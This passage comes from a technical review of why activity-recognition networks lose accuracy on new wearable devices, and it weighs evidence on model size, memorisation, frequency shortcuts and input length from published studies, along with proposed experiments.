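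The simulation supports the mechanism but doesn't show that larger networks are more affected by it, because it varied what the model could memorise and not the model's size. Bayat and colleagues found further support in a practical test. They used a helper model to predict examples it hadn't trained on, then made the main model's training focus on those the helper got wrong. This change in training raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%.

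A modest network may have room to memorise exceptions, because doing so may take only a few neurons. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the memorised exceptions to a small share of a network's neurons, which strongly affected accuracy on the exceptions in the training data but had little effect on other examples.

The most direct test of model size found no harm from increasing it. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of network in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They used ordinary training and continued until the networks fitted nearly all of the training data. The rare groups were very small. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

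| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Larger is better | Little change | Larger is better |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pretrained ResNet-152 was about 18% lower than that of a pretrained ResNet-18. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown. Small sensor networks often start from random weights, and for those the relevant row is the one with unchanged results, which gives no reason to prefer or avoid a large network for robustness.

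LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of network size can depend on how often each label appears in training. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters and didn't stop training early, so that any overfitting would have time to develop. When they balanced the labels with a suitable method, larger networks did better on the worst group, by up to 12% among networks that fitted all their training data and up to 40% among those that didn't. With unbalanced labels or an unsuitable balancing method, larger networks did no better or somewhat worse. The harm was clearest on CivilComments, a set of online comments with almost eight non-toxic comments for every toxic one.

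Balancing labels is easier than balancing groups, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the cue. But when examples of the rarer label were shown more often on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training, probably because the network saw the same few exceptions so often that it memorised them. Removing examples of the common label worked better on CelebA, but it did harm on Waterbirds, where it also removed some of the few landbirds photographed over water.

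HARVAR has about two windows of other activity for each window of walking, which is a milder imbalance than in any of the three unbalanced datasets that LaBonte and colleagues used. Balancing the windows would still be easy, and it could show whether a difference between a small and a large network comes from size or from the mix of labels.

### Two theorems with opposite messages

Mathematical results exist on both sides. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) proved that larger models can be more robust. The model it studied resembles a one-hidden-layer network whose first set of weights is random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. It predicts a number instead of a class, and its size is the number of hidden units.

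They assumed that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and that the correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with noise added in training. A shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction but doesn't change the weights. They call a shift hard if the test data vary relatively more in directions where the training data varied little. A new watch that records stronger fast vibrations than the old one might be an example. The results hold in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units all grow in proportion.

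If the model has more hidden units than training examples and no regularisation, its errors with and without the shift lie on a straight line as its size varies:

$$E_{\text{shifted}} = E_0 + b\,E_{\text{unshifted}}$$

For a hard shift that leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged, $b$ is at least 1. Subtracting the unshifted error from both sides gives the gap, $E_0 + (b-1)E_{\text{unshifted}}$. Adding hidden units lowers the unshifted error or leaves it the same, so the gap can't grow.

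Developers usually choose the strength of regularisation using data like their training data. When Tripuraneni and colleagues did this in their model, the error under a hard shift no longer fell steadily as the model grew. It rose over some model sizes before falling again.

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) gives a much more pessimistic result for classifiers that fit their training data exactly. In its setting, each input contains a true signal, a spurious signal and a lot of noise. The true signal always points towards the right label. The spurious signal's relationship to the label depends on a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, which varies between data sources. The training data come from two sources, for example one with $\theta = 1$ and one with $\theta = 0$. A good classifier should work for any $\theta$.

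For a linear classifier, let $c$ be its weight on the true signal and $s$ its weight on the spurious one. Its error is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{c + \theta s}{\text{noise}}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the upper tail of the normal curve, so $Q(0)$ is one half. If $s$ is at least as large as $c$ and both are positive, then $\theta = -c/s$ makes the numerator zero, and the classifier does no better than a coin toss on that source. Wald and colleagues proved that for suitable signal strengths and many more input dimensions than examples, any method that separates the training data with some margin ends up in this position with a probability of at least 99%.

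In this setting, there is a robust classifier that fits the training data exactly, but no method can reliably tell it apart from the others that fit. A method that gives up the exact fit can find a robust classifier. It trains one classifier per source on half of the data, then uses the other half to decide how to combine the two, requiring the combined classifier to treat both sources alike. The second step sets only two numbers, so it can't memorise the data.

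The theorems don't contradict each other, because they assume different kinds of shift:

| Assumption | Tripuraneni and colleagues | Wald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Random features, predicting a number | Linear classifier |
| Effect of the shift | Inputs vary differently, but the same input means the same thing | A cue relates differently to the label |
| Training data | One source | Two known sources |
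| Fit to the training data | Exact, without regularisation | Exact, with a margin |
| Dimensions | Examples, inputs and hidden units grow in proportion | Far more input dimensions than examples |
| Result | The gap shrinks or stays the same as the model grows | The worst-case error is at least 50% |

The first theorem is closer to a change of watch if the new watch only makes some vibrations stronger or weaker, and the same readings still indicate the same activity. The second is closer if a rattle accompanies walking on one watch and arm movements in the kitchen on another. A real change of watch may well alter both the strength of the vibrations and the activity they indicate.

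The second theorem also concerns exact fitting rather than size itself. A small network may fit a small dataset exactly, and a large one may not fit its data exactly if training stops early. Most networks in HARVAR-style tests are trained on data from only one device. Nothing in that data distinguishes a quirk of the device from a real property of walking, so avoiding an exact fit wouldn't be enough to make a network robust.

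Fitting the training data less closely can even increase a model's reliance on a spurious cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) showed this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and labels that depend only on the true feature. With more examples than input dimensions and no regularisation, the regression learned no spurious correlation on average, but adding regularisation made it learn one.

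An example with two inputs shows why. Suppose the label equals a true feature, a cue has a correlation of 0.9 with that feature, and both inputs have a variance of 1. With unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, the regression gives the true feature a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of 0. A penalty of 0.1 changes these weights to 0.725 and 0.225, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights on similar inputs than for one large weight. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies in a range where the regression has already learned part of the cue and would learn more of it if the penalty rose. Tuning a model on data from the old watch could therefore make it worse on the new one, even if the model memorises nothing.

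In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, strong regularisation had the opposite effect and helped large models trained with equal group weights. Those models could memorise exceptions, and the penalty discouraged this. The regression had more examples than inputs, so it couldn't memorise exceptions.

### Double descent

According to the classical view, error on new data falls as a model grows, then rises once the model is large enough to fit noise in its training data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues showed in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) that the error of neural networks often peaks at about the size where the network can only just fit all its training data, then falls again as the network gets larger.

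They suggest that at the peak there is effectively only one way to fit the data, so even a few wrong labels can distort the whole solution. A much larger network can fit the data in many ways, including some that fit the wrong labels and still predict well on other inputs. The peak was most pronounced when some labels were wrong, but it also appeared with correct labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

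We can't locate the peak from the number of parameters alone. Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no errors. Longer training raises effective model complexity. More training examples, wrong labels and artificially varied training images all move the peak towards larger networks. The same network could be on one side of the peak after a few passes through the data and on the other side after thousands.

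More data can greatly reduce error near this boundary. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (Zhouluo, 2026) fitted a curve with 101 adjustable numbers to noisy points. Increasing the number of training points from 50 to 150 cut the squared error on new points from 20.64 to 0.095. In the study's experiments on photographs, more training data consistently helped, but more complex networks didn't consistently do better or worse.

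These experiments used test data from the same source as the training data. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the peak also occurs under shift in their model. In a comparison of two or three sizes, larger models could therefore do worse or better, depending on where the sizes fall relative to the peak.

This is a difficulty for HARVAR, because the small and large networks may not differ in whether they can memorise the training data. Fifteen people recorded for about 30 minutes each provide roughly 13,500 two-second windows, if the windows don't overlap. Even TinyHAR has almost twice that many parameters. All three networks may be able to memorise the data, or early stopping may have prevented all of them from doing so.

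### Testing the explanation on sensor networks

In the pruning test by Bento and colleagues, removing most of the weights didn't shrink the fall, which counts against a simple link between size and overfitting. The strongest result for such a link is on tissue images from a new hospital, where a larger generative classifier did worse, but scores on that dataset vary a lot between training runs.

The easiest new evidence to collect would be the networks' scores on their own training data. If TinyHAR fits its training windows as closely as Attend and Discriminate does, a difference in memorising can't explain why one network's score falls further than the other's. If only the larger network reaches 100%, memorising remains a possible explanation.

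Scores on the new watch during training would be more informative. If a network first learns a quirk of the training watch and later corrects it, its score on the new watch should start low and then rise. A large network that memorises the training data has no need to make that correction, so its score should stay low while a small network's rises. If both scores follow the same course, memorising doesn't explain the difference between the networks. The researchers would have to train past the usual stopping point, because stopping early could hide the difference, and use the new watch's data only to measure scores, not to choose when to stop.

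HARVAR also contains a natural group of exceptions, the three participants who held the treadmill's rails. When one of them is left out for testing, a network that memorises should label the other two people's walking correctly but fail on the third person's. If larger networks do this more than smaller ones, that would be weak evidence of memorising, because there are only three such people, and it wouldn't show that the networks had memorised anything about the device.

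A stronger test would use the wristbands' simultaneous recordings. Researchers could train on Bluesense windows and replace 4% of them with Empatica recordings of the same moments, all at one sampling rate. They would know the brand of each window, though they don't know which windows contain the rattle, so they could give each combination of brand and activity equal weight. They would then repeat this with 10%, 25% and 50% Empatica windows, training networks that differ only in width several times each.

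If memorising is the problem, the few Empatica windows should help narrow networks much more than wide ones on new Empatica recordings, because a wide network can memorise those windows and keep using the Bluesense quirk for the rest. This difference should disappear as the share of Empatica windows approaches 50%. If narrow and wide networks improve equally at every share, memorised exceptions don't explain why larger networks fall further, and any extra fall would have to come from what they learn from the ordinary windows.

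## Do networks rely on fine detail that new conditions change?

Khaked and colleagues suggest that a high sampling rate may lead a model to rely on "nuanced high-frequency features", making it less robust to change. They didn't filter any frequencies out of their recordings, so they couldn't test this.

The hypothesis is that extra samples expose fast components of the signal that predict the activity in the training data, and that the network uses them even though the slower movement of the arm would be enough. A new device or position would then change the fast components, or change which activity they go with. This would count as overfitting to the training conditions.

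### A vibration from one watch strap

Suppose an arm swings at 2 Hz during walking, and the strap of one watch vibrates at 40 Hz whenever its wearer walks. If the vibration is a tenth as large as the swing, the signal is

$$x(t) = \sin(2\pi \cdot 2t) + 0.1\,\sin(2\pi \cdot 40t)$$

A 100 Hz watch records both parts. A 64 Hz watch with a proper low-pass filter records only the swing, so a network trained on its data can't learn anything about the strap.

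Even a vibration this small can affect some filters more than the arm's swing does. *DeepWalking* (2018), which estimates walking speed from phone sensors, found most of the signal's power between 0 and 15 Hz and filtered out the rest as noise. But a convolutional filter in the HARVAR networks covers only five readings at a time, during which the arm hardly moves. For a wave of size $A$ and frequency $f$, the largest change from one reading to the next is $2A\sin(\pi f/f_s)$. At a sampling rate $f_s$ of 100 Hz, this is 0.126 for the swing and 0.190 for the strap's vibration, so a filter that subtracts neighbouring readings responds more strongly to the vibration. Detecting the swing means combining readings over about half a second.

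The example shows that a network could easily learn such a vibration, but not that real straps vibrate this way or that the Bluesense recordings contain anything similar.

### Patterns in photographs that people can't see

The best evidence that networks use detail of this kind comes from images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied patterns that predict a label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. With labels $y$ of 1 or −1, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label:

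$$E[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if some of this correlation remains after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each image, and non-robust otherwise.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify images, researchers took a training image, such as a dog, and picked another class, such as cat. They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network labelled the image as a cat. The image still looked like a dog to a person, but the researchers labelled it "cat" and trained a new network only on images made this way. The table gives the new network's accuracy, in percent, on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

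| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, all images of a class get the same wrong label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network in the last row did much better, even though everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The faint patterns must therefore predict labels on new images too, so they aren't accidents of the training set.

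Not every failure under attack comes from such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. For wearables, a bigger limitation is that this evidence comes from deliberate attacks, and a new wristband isn't one. Non-robust features also don't have to be high-frequency.

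In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into a high-frequency part, which contains sharp edges and fine texture, and a low-frequency part, which contains gradual changes in brightness. They found examples that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-frequency part alone, which people can barely see, but misclassified from the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original. They point out that using high frequencies isn't the same as overfitting, because this information can also be predictive in the validation and test sets.

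They then trained networks on only one part and tested them on complete images. Networks trained on low frequencies reached 62 to 77%, depending on where the researchers split the frequencies. Those trained on high frequencies reached only 9 to 20%, although they fitted their training images almost perfectly. This comparison puts the high-frequency networks at a disadvantage, because they were not trained on the low frequencies that dominate a complete image.

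Wang and colleagues compared four designs (LeNet, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet) and found that more accurate networks didn't rely more on high frequencies. ResNet was the most accurate and had a weaker tendency to use them. Training with Mixup made a network use them much more. This counts slightly against the hypothesis, because Bento and colleagues found that Mixup also raised an activity-recognition network's score on unfamiliar datasets, though their data were very different from Wang's.

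### What happens when researchers remove a band

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran an experiment closer to the one needed to answer this question. They put a filter in front of a network, then trained and tested the network with the filter in place. The test images were either ordinary or altered by noise, blur, weather and other effects. The low-pass filter kept about 22% of the frequency components on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. The high-pass filter was much milder and removed only the very lowest frequencies. Scores are accuracy in percent, and scores under shift are averages over 15 kinds of alteration for CIFAR-10 and 12 for ImageNet.

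| Data | Frequencies kept | Ordinary images | Altered images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 96.3 | 77.3 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Low only | 92.4 | 83.0 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | All but the lowest | 93.8 | 67.5 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet | All | 76.2 | 50.9 | 25.3 |
| ImageNet | Low only | 70.8 | 52.4 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet | All but the lowest | 75.0 | 47.9 | 27.1 |

On CIFAR-10, removing high frequencies halved the drop in score from ordinary to altered images. More than half of that improvement came from a higher score on altered images, as the hypothesis predicts. On ImageNet, the drop shrank by 6.9 points, but 5.4 of those came from a lower score on ordinary images and only 1.5 from a higher score on altered images.

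The averages also combine opposite effects. On CIFAR-10 images distorted as if seen through rough glass, the low-pass filter raised accuracy from 56.8% to 87.7%. On foggy ImageNet images, it lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 40.3%, while removing only the lowest frequencies raised it to 64.6%. Blur and noise mostly change fine detail, whereas fog mostly changes the gradual variation in brightness across the image. A network does better without the frequencies that the shift disturbs, which can be the low ones.

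Even this rule has exceptions, because two disturbances can change the same frequencies in an image and still have very different effects on a network. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network without this training.

A network trained with AutoAugment, which varies the training images with a learned mixture of transformations, was more accurate than the low-pass network on both ordinary and altered CIFAR-10 images, without removing any frequencies. Its accuracy was 96.9% on the ordinary images and 86.1% on the altered ones.

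### Frequency shortcuts and larger networks

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network relies on heavily to recognise a class. The frequencies can be high or low, and may correspond to a texture, a shape or a colour. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) identified these shortcuts by removing one frequency at a time from the images of a class, measuring how much worse the network did, and keeping only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most.

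On a ten-class version of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras when the images contained only 5% of their frequencies. It also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras when they contained only those frequencies. The larger ResNet-50 relied less on this shortcut, recognising 16% of zebras in the same kind of test. But it had a new shortcut for airliners, recognising 54% of them from 5% of the frequencies, compared with 8% for the ResNet-18. Its shortcut for container ships was also stronger: it recognised 70% of them, compared with 54% for the ResNet-18.

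The researchers then tested the networks on drawings, sculptures, toys and similar images of related objects, such as fishing vessels in place of container ships. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 36.7% for the ResNet-18 and from 86.2% to 37.4% for the ResNet-50. The larger network's accuracy fell less mainly because it started lower. The objects changed as well as the type of image, so this test doesn't isolate input shift. The networks labelled at most 6% of horses as zebras. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned stripes and not the animal's shape, although not labelling a horse as a zebra is hardly a mistake.

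Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) developed a faster search in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* and applied it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The search tries random combinations of frequencies and repeatedly narrows down the best ones until about 5% of the frequencies remain. The table shows how many classes each network could still recognise from these frequencies in more than 10% or more than 60% of images. ViT-B is a transformer, and CCT combines a transformer with convolutional layers.

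| Network | Classes above 10% | Classes above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 18 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 30 |
| CCT | 781 | 88 |

On ImageNet, the larger ResNet had more weak shortcuts and about as many strong ones. On CIFAR-10, the number of classes with a strong shortcut fell with network size, from six for ResNet-18 to three for ResNet-34 and two for ResNet-50. So greater size doesn't prevent shortcuts, but these results don't show that it generally makes them worse. The ImageNet counts may also partly reflect skill, because a better network can probably recognise more from an incomplete image.

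Relying on shortcuts didn't always make a network less robust. CCT and ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (80.6% and 80.1%), but on altered images CCT scored 57.7% and ResNet-50 48.9%, even though CCT had many more shortcuts. Noise and weather effects leave much of the texture in place, so a network that uses texture can still do well. On cartoons, paintings and other renditions, where the texture is missing or different, the networks did worse on classes with shortcuts than on other classes. By the same logic, relying on a fast vibration in wristband data is harmful only if the new conditions change that vibration.

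### Don't networks learn simple, slow patterns first?

A serious objection to this is that neural networks tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, so a network should learn the arm swing long before the strap vibration. If the swing is enough to recognise walking, learning anything else would do little to reduce the network's training error.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with between 5 and 50 cycles each:

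$$\lambda(z) = \sum_i A_i \sin(2\pi k_i z + \varphi_i)$$

The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest. Once the network had learned all the waves, small random changes to its weights damaged its fit to the fast ones most. This preference for slow variation is called spectral bias.

But "frequency" has a different meaning here. In this experiment it describes how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes. In a watch recording it describes how quickly the readings change over time. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) calls these response frequency and input frequency. Some possible rules for recognising walking show the difference:

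| Rule | Input frequency | Response frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Walking if the arm swing is large | Low | Low |
| Walking if the 40 Hz vibration is strong | High | Low |
| Walking if the size of the swing lies in any of many narrow ranges | Low | High |

Spectral bias makes the last rule hard to learn. It doesn't favour the swing over the vibration, because the output can change smoothly as either movement gets stronger.

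In practice the two kinds of frequency are connected. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) confirmed in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that image classifiers have a spectral bias, and found that it is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. Wang and colleagues found in 2019 that a ResNet-18 learned low image frequencies first. They suspect this happens because people label pictures by what they can see, so the visible low frequencies correlate more reliably with the labels. This explanation is weaker for activity data, where the label records what the wearer was doing, not what the recording looks like.

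*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes how networks prefer simple features, but a simple feature can still be a high-frequency one. The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues tested this with small generated images in four classes. One class had frequencies from a single band, while the others had a wider mix. A ResNet-18 started with whatever separated the classes most easily, so it learned the single-band class first in all four versions of the data, including the one where that band was the highest.

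A strap vibration could be the simplest cue in the same way. It may look much the same in every walking window, while the arm swing varies with the person and the treadmill speed and almost disappears when someone holds the rails. A network biased towards simple cues would then learn the vibration first, even though that cue fails on another watch. So a network can have this bias and still rely on fast detail that new conditions change.

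This answer supports only half of what Khaked and colleagues proposed. If the fast cue is simple, a small network can learn it as easily as a large one, so the explanation would apply to sampling rate but not to network size. TinyHAR's filters are as long as those of the two larger networks, and all three networks failed when the Bluesense changed wrists. For size to matter too, the fast detail would have to be so complicated that only a large network could use it, and the preference for simple features would then make the large network less likely to learn it early.

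### Frequency-based recognition across phone datasets

In *GenHAR*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an activity recogniser frequencies as input instead of readings over time. The task was to tell apart walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs, and standing or sitting. They trained on one of four public datasets, which had different people, devices and placements, tested on another, and averaged the accuracy over all 12 pairs.

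GenHAR first splits each six-second window into waves of different frequencies. Every wave has an amplitude, which is its size, and a phase, which describes where in its cycle it starts. The network receives only the amplitudes. Hong and colleagues compared this with other inputs:

| Input | Average accuracy on another dataset |
|---|---|
| Amplitudes | 81.4% |
| Amplitudes and phases | 74.5% |
| Readings over time | 67.9% |
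| Phases | 50.2% |

Including phase in the network's input lowered its score by seven points. A likely reason is that phase depends on when the window starts. In a steady walk, starting the window a tenth of a second later shifts the phase of a 2 Hz component by 72 degrees and that of a 5 Hz component by 180 degrees, but hardly changes their amplitudes. Hong and colleagues also consider phase more sensitive to noise and to the device's orientation.

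This is good evidence that detail available in training can hurt performance on another dataset. It doesn't show whether fast vibrations have this effect, because all the data was sampled at 20 Hz and so contained nothing above 10 Hz. The researchers mention cutting off high frequencies to save computation in future, but they didn't try it.

Part of the gain may even come from removing the lowest frequency, because GenHAR discards each channel's average over the window. For an accelerometer, that average largely reflects gravity and therefore the device's angle, so new conditions change it a lot. If a phone that was upright in training is tilted by 45 degrees, the reading along its long axis falls from 1 to about 0.71 times gravity. A fair test would also remove the average from the time-based input.

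The computation figures appear to fit the pattern that Khaked and colleagues described. GenHAR used 52,000 operations per prediction, while the three best competing methods used 333,000, 530,000 and 1,136,000 and had accuracies of 71.5%, 62.7% and 62.7%, respectively. But the methods differ in almost everything, and Hong and colleagues give only scores on other datasets in this comparison, without the original scores needed to calculate how far each method fell. UniHAR had the fewest parameters, 15,000 compared with GenHAR's 25,000, but did not perform best.

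GenHAR's accuracy in everyday use varied by activity. Among six delivery couriers in Beijing, it was right 82.4% of the time for walking and 88.1% for descending stairs, but only 54.5% for climbing them.

### Testing one band at a time

For wearables, the closest study to a test that removes a frequency band is Bicer and colleagues' comparison of younger and older wearers. Lowering the sampling rate from 50 to 10 Hz removed most of the information above 5 Hz but barely changed the drop in performance between the two groups. The study did not change the device or its position.

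A direct test could extend the earlier comparison of full and smoothed windows to other frequency bands, using the Bluesense recordings from HARVAR. Researchers would remove one band at a time, such as 0–5, 5–15, 15–32 or 32–50 Hz, from both the training and the test data, then measure how much performance falls when a model trained on one wrist is tested on the other. The low bands are important to include because the change between wrists may be in the slow part of the signal, as it is with fog.

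The in-distribution score has to stay about the same, or the result is hard to read. In this table the first row has the approximate HARVAR averages and the other two are invented:

| Data | Same wrist | Other wrist | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Band removed, result A | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Band removed, result B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Result A would be strong evidence that the missing band caused most of the fall. In result B, the fall shrinks by almost as much, but only because the network has become worse on the original wrist. If removing a band lowers the in-distribution score, researchers can train the unfiltered network on fewer people until its in-distribution score matches the filtered network's, then compare how far each network's score falls.

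A different test needs no retraining. Both wrists were recorded at the same time, so researchers could combine the slow part of the left wrist's signal with the fast part of the right wrist's, then give the mixed windows to a network trained on the right wrist. If the fast part caused the fall in F1, restoring it should raise F1 from about 0.41 back towards 0.86. If F1 stays low, they could try the opposite mixture, with the slow part from the right wrist. The mixed windows are artificial, which might itself keep F1 low, but a large recovery would be hard to explain any other way.

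Running both tests on a narrow and a wide version of the same network would show whether the wide one relies more on fine detail. If it does, removing or restoring the fast band should help it more than the narrow one.

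## Does a longer input by itself make a network more fragile?

In HARVAR, a two-second window holds 600 numbers at 100 Hz (200 readings on each of three axes) and 384 at 64 Hz. A mathematical argument suggests that the longer window makes a network more vulnerable to the worst possible small change to its input, whatever the extra numbers contain. Switching to a new watch is a natural shift, not a deliberate attack, so the argument can't show that accuracy on a new watch falls further with the longer window.

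It is still worth examining because it would apply even to extra readings that carry no information. Also, in a related theorem, network size has the opposite effect from the one Khaked and colleagues proposed.

### Small changes that add up

A network is trained to reduce its loss, a number that is high when its predictions are bad. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for input $i$, which is how fast the loss rises as that input rises. If each input changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the loss changes by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$.

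Now suppose an attacker may change each of $d$ inputs by at most $e$. The worst choice is to raise every input with a positive gradient by $e$ and lower every input with a negative gradient by $e$. All the terms then add up:

$$\Delta L \approx e\sum_{i=1}^{d}|g_i|$$

This is a first-order result, meaning it treats the loss as a straight line near the input, so it is accurate only for small changes to the input.

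Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that each gradient shrinks more slowly than $1/d$, the rate that would keep the sum the same for longer inputs. Training starts from random weights, which engineers scale so that a neuron's output stays about equally large however many inputs it adds up. Random terms partly cancel, so the weights need to be about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Adding up $d$ gradients of that size gives $\sqrt{d}$.

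Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth holds for common fully connected and convolutional networks before training, almost regardless of their layers. In this argument, fragility therefore depends on the length of the input, not the size of the network.

Random errors behave differently, because they cancel too. This table shows the effect on the loss when every gradient has a size of exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$:

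| Change to the window | 384 inputs | 600 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Every input changes by $e$ in the worst direction | $19.6e$ | $24.5e$ |
| Every input changes by $e$ in a random direction (typical effect) | $e$ | $e$ |

With the longer window, the network is 25% more vulnerable to an attacker but no more vulnerable to random noise. The effect of a new watch probably falls between the two, because its errors aren't independent from one reading to the next but also don't follow the network's gradients.

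The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested some. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The sum of the gradients still grew like $\sqrt{d}$, and the networks became more vulnerable to deliberately altered images. Their accuracy on unaltered images didn't depend on image size. Adversarial training, which here means training on the altered images, weakened the link between size and vulnerability. Strong enough adversarial training removed the link, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

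A single layer shows why ordinary training can leave the problem unsolved. Suppose every reading appears twice in the input. The output then depends only on the sum of each pair's weights. Because the two copies are identical, each training step changes both weights equally, so any random initial difference between them remains. That difference doesn't affect the output while the copies are equal, but an attacker can exploit it by pushing them in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduces the difference because it includes inputs whose copies differ.

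### The reply that the data matter

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, argue that what limits robustness is how the data are spread, and not the number of inputs as such. They consider inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible inputs. For a random example of that class, they proved a lower bound on the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong or that a change of total length $r$ can move it to another class:

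$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}$$

This version includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). $U$ is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if its examples are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Changing every input value by $e$ produces a change of length $r = e\sqrt{d}$. If $U$ stayed fixed, longer inputs would soon make almost every example vulnerable. But neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so real images occupy a tiny part of the space and $U$ is enormous. $U$ can grow fast enough with $d$ to cancel the effect.

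Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the digits got larger. Yet the best possible robustness can't have changed, because a classifier for the large digits can average each block and then use the best classifier for the small ones. If no pixel changes by more than $e$, no block average does either, so the extra pixels don't help an attacker fool this classifier.

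Adversarially trained networks fit this reasoning. Each doubling of the image's width and height doubled the length of the change they could withstand, so the change per pixel stayed the same. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training. In another comparison, CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 inputs were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136, so the kind of image mattered even when the number of inputs was nearly the same.

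A slow movement recorded at a high sampling rate resembles an enlarged image of a digit, since neighbouring readings are almost equal. Real photographs are a harder case because higher resolution also adds detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images, which they reduced to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows this change for two of the food networks, in millionths, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

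| ResNet-50 | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.5 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial training | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 |

Both networks became easier to fool at higher resolutions, but the kind of training mattered more than the resolution. The adversarially trained network at 400 pixels withstood a change four times as large as the ordinarily trained one did at 64 pixels.

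Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the number of inputs, $d$, by 39. If vulnerability grew like $\sqrt{d}$, the mean squared change needed would fall 39-fold. For the most robust network at each resolution, it fell about sixfold on the food images and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated images. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the generated images, it fell about 130-fold, well over the predicted 39-fold.

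One type of model in the study resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so its network always receives an input of the same length. On food images, the change needed to fool the undefended version still fell about 6.5-fold. Something besides the length of the network's input must contribute, perhaps the finer detail in the images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also estimated how tightly each class clusters. The classes occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space as resolution rose. The clusters were so tight that the formula above gives a probability below zero, and therefore no guarantee. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from geometry or from the design of the networks.

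### A law of robustness

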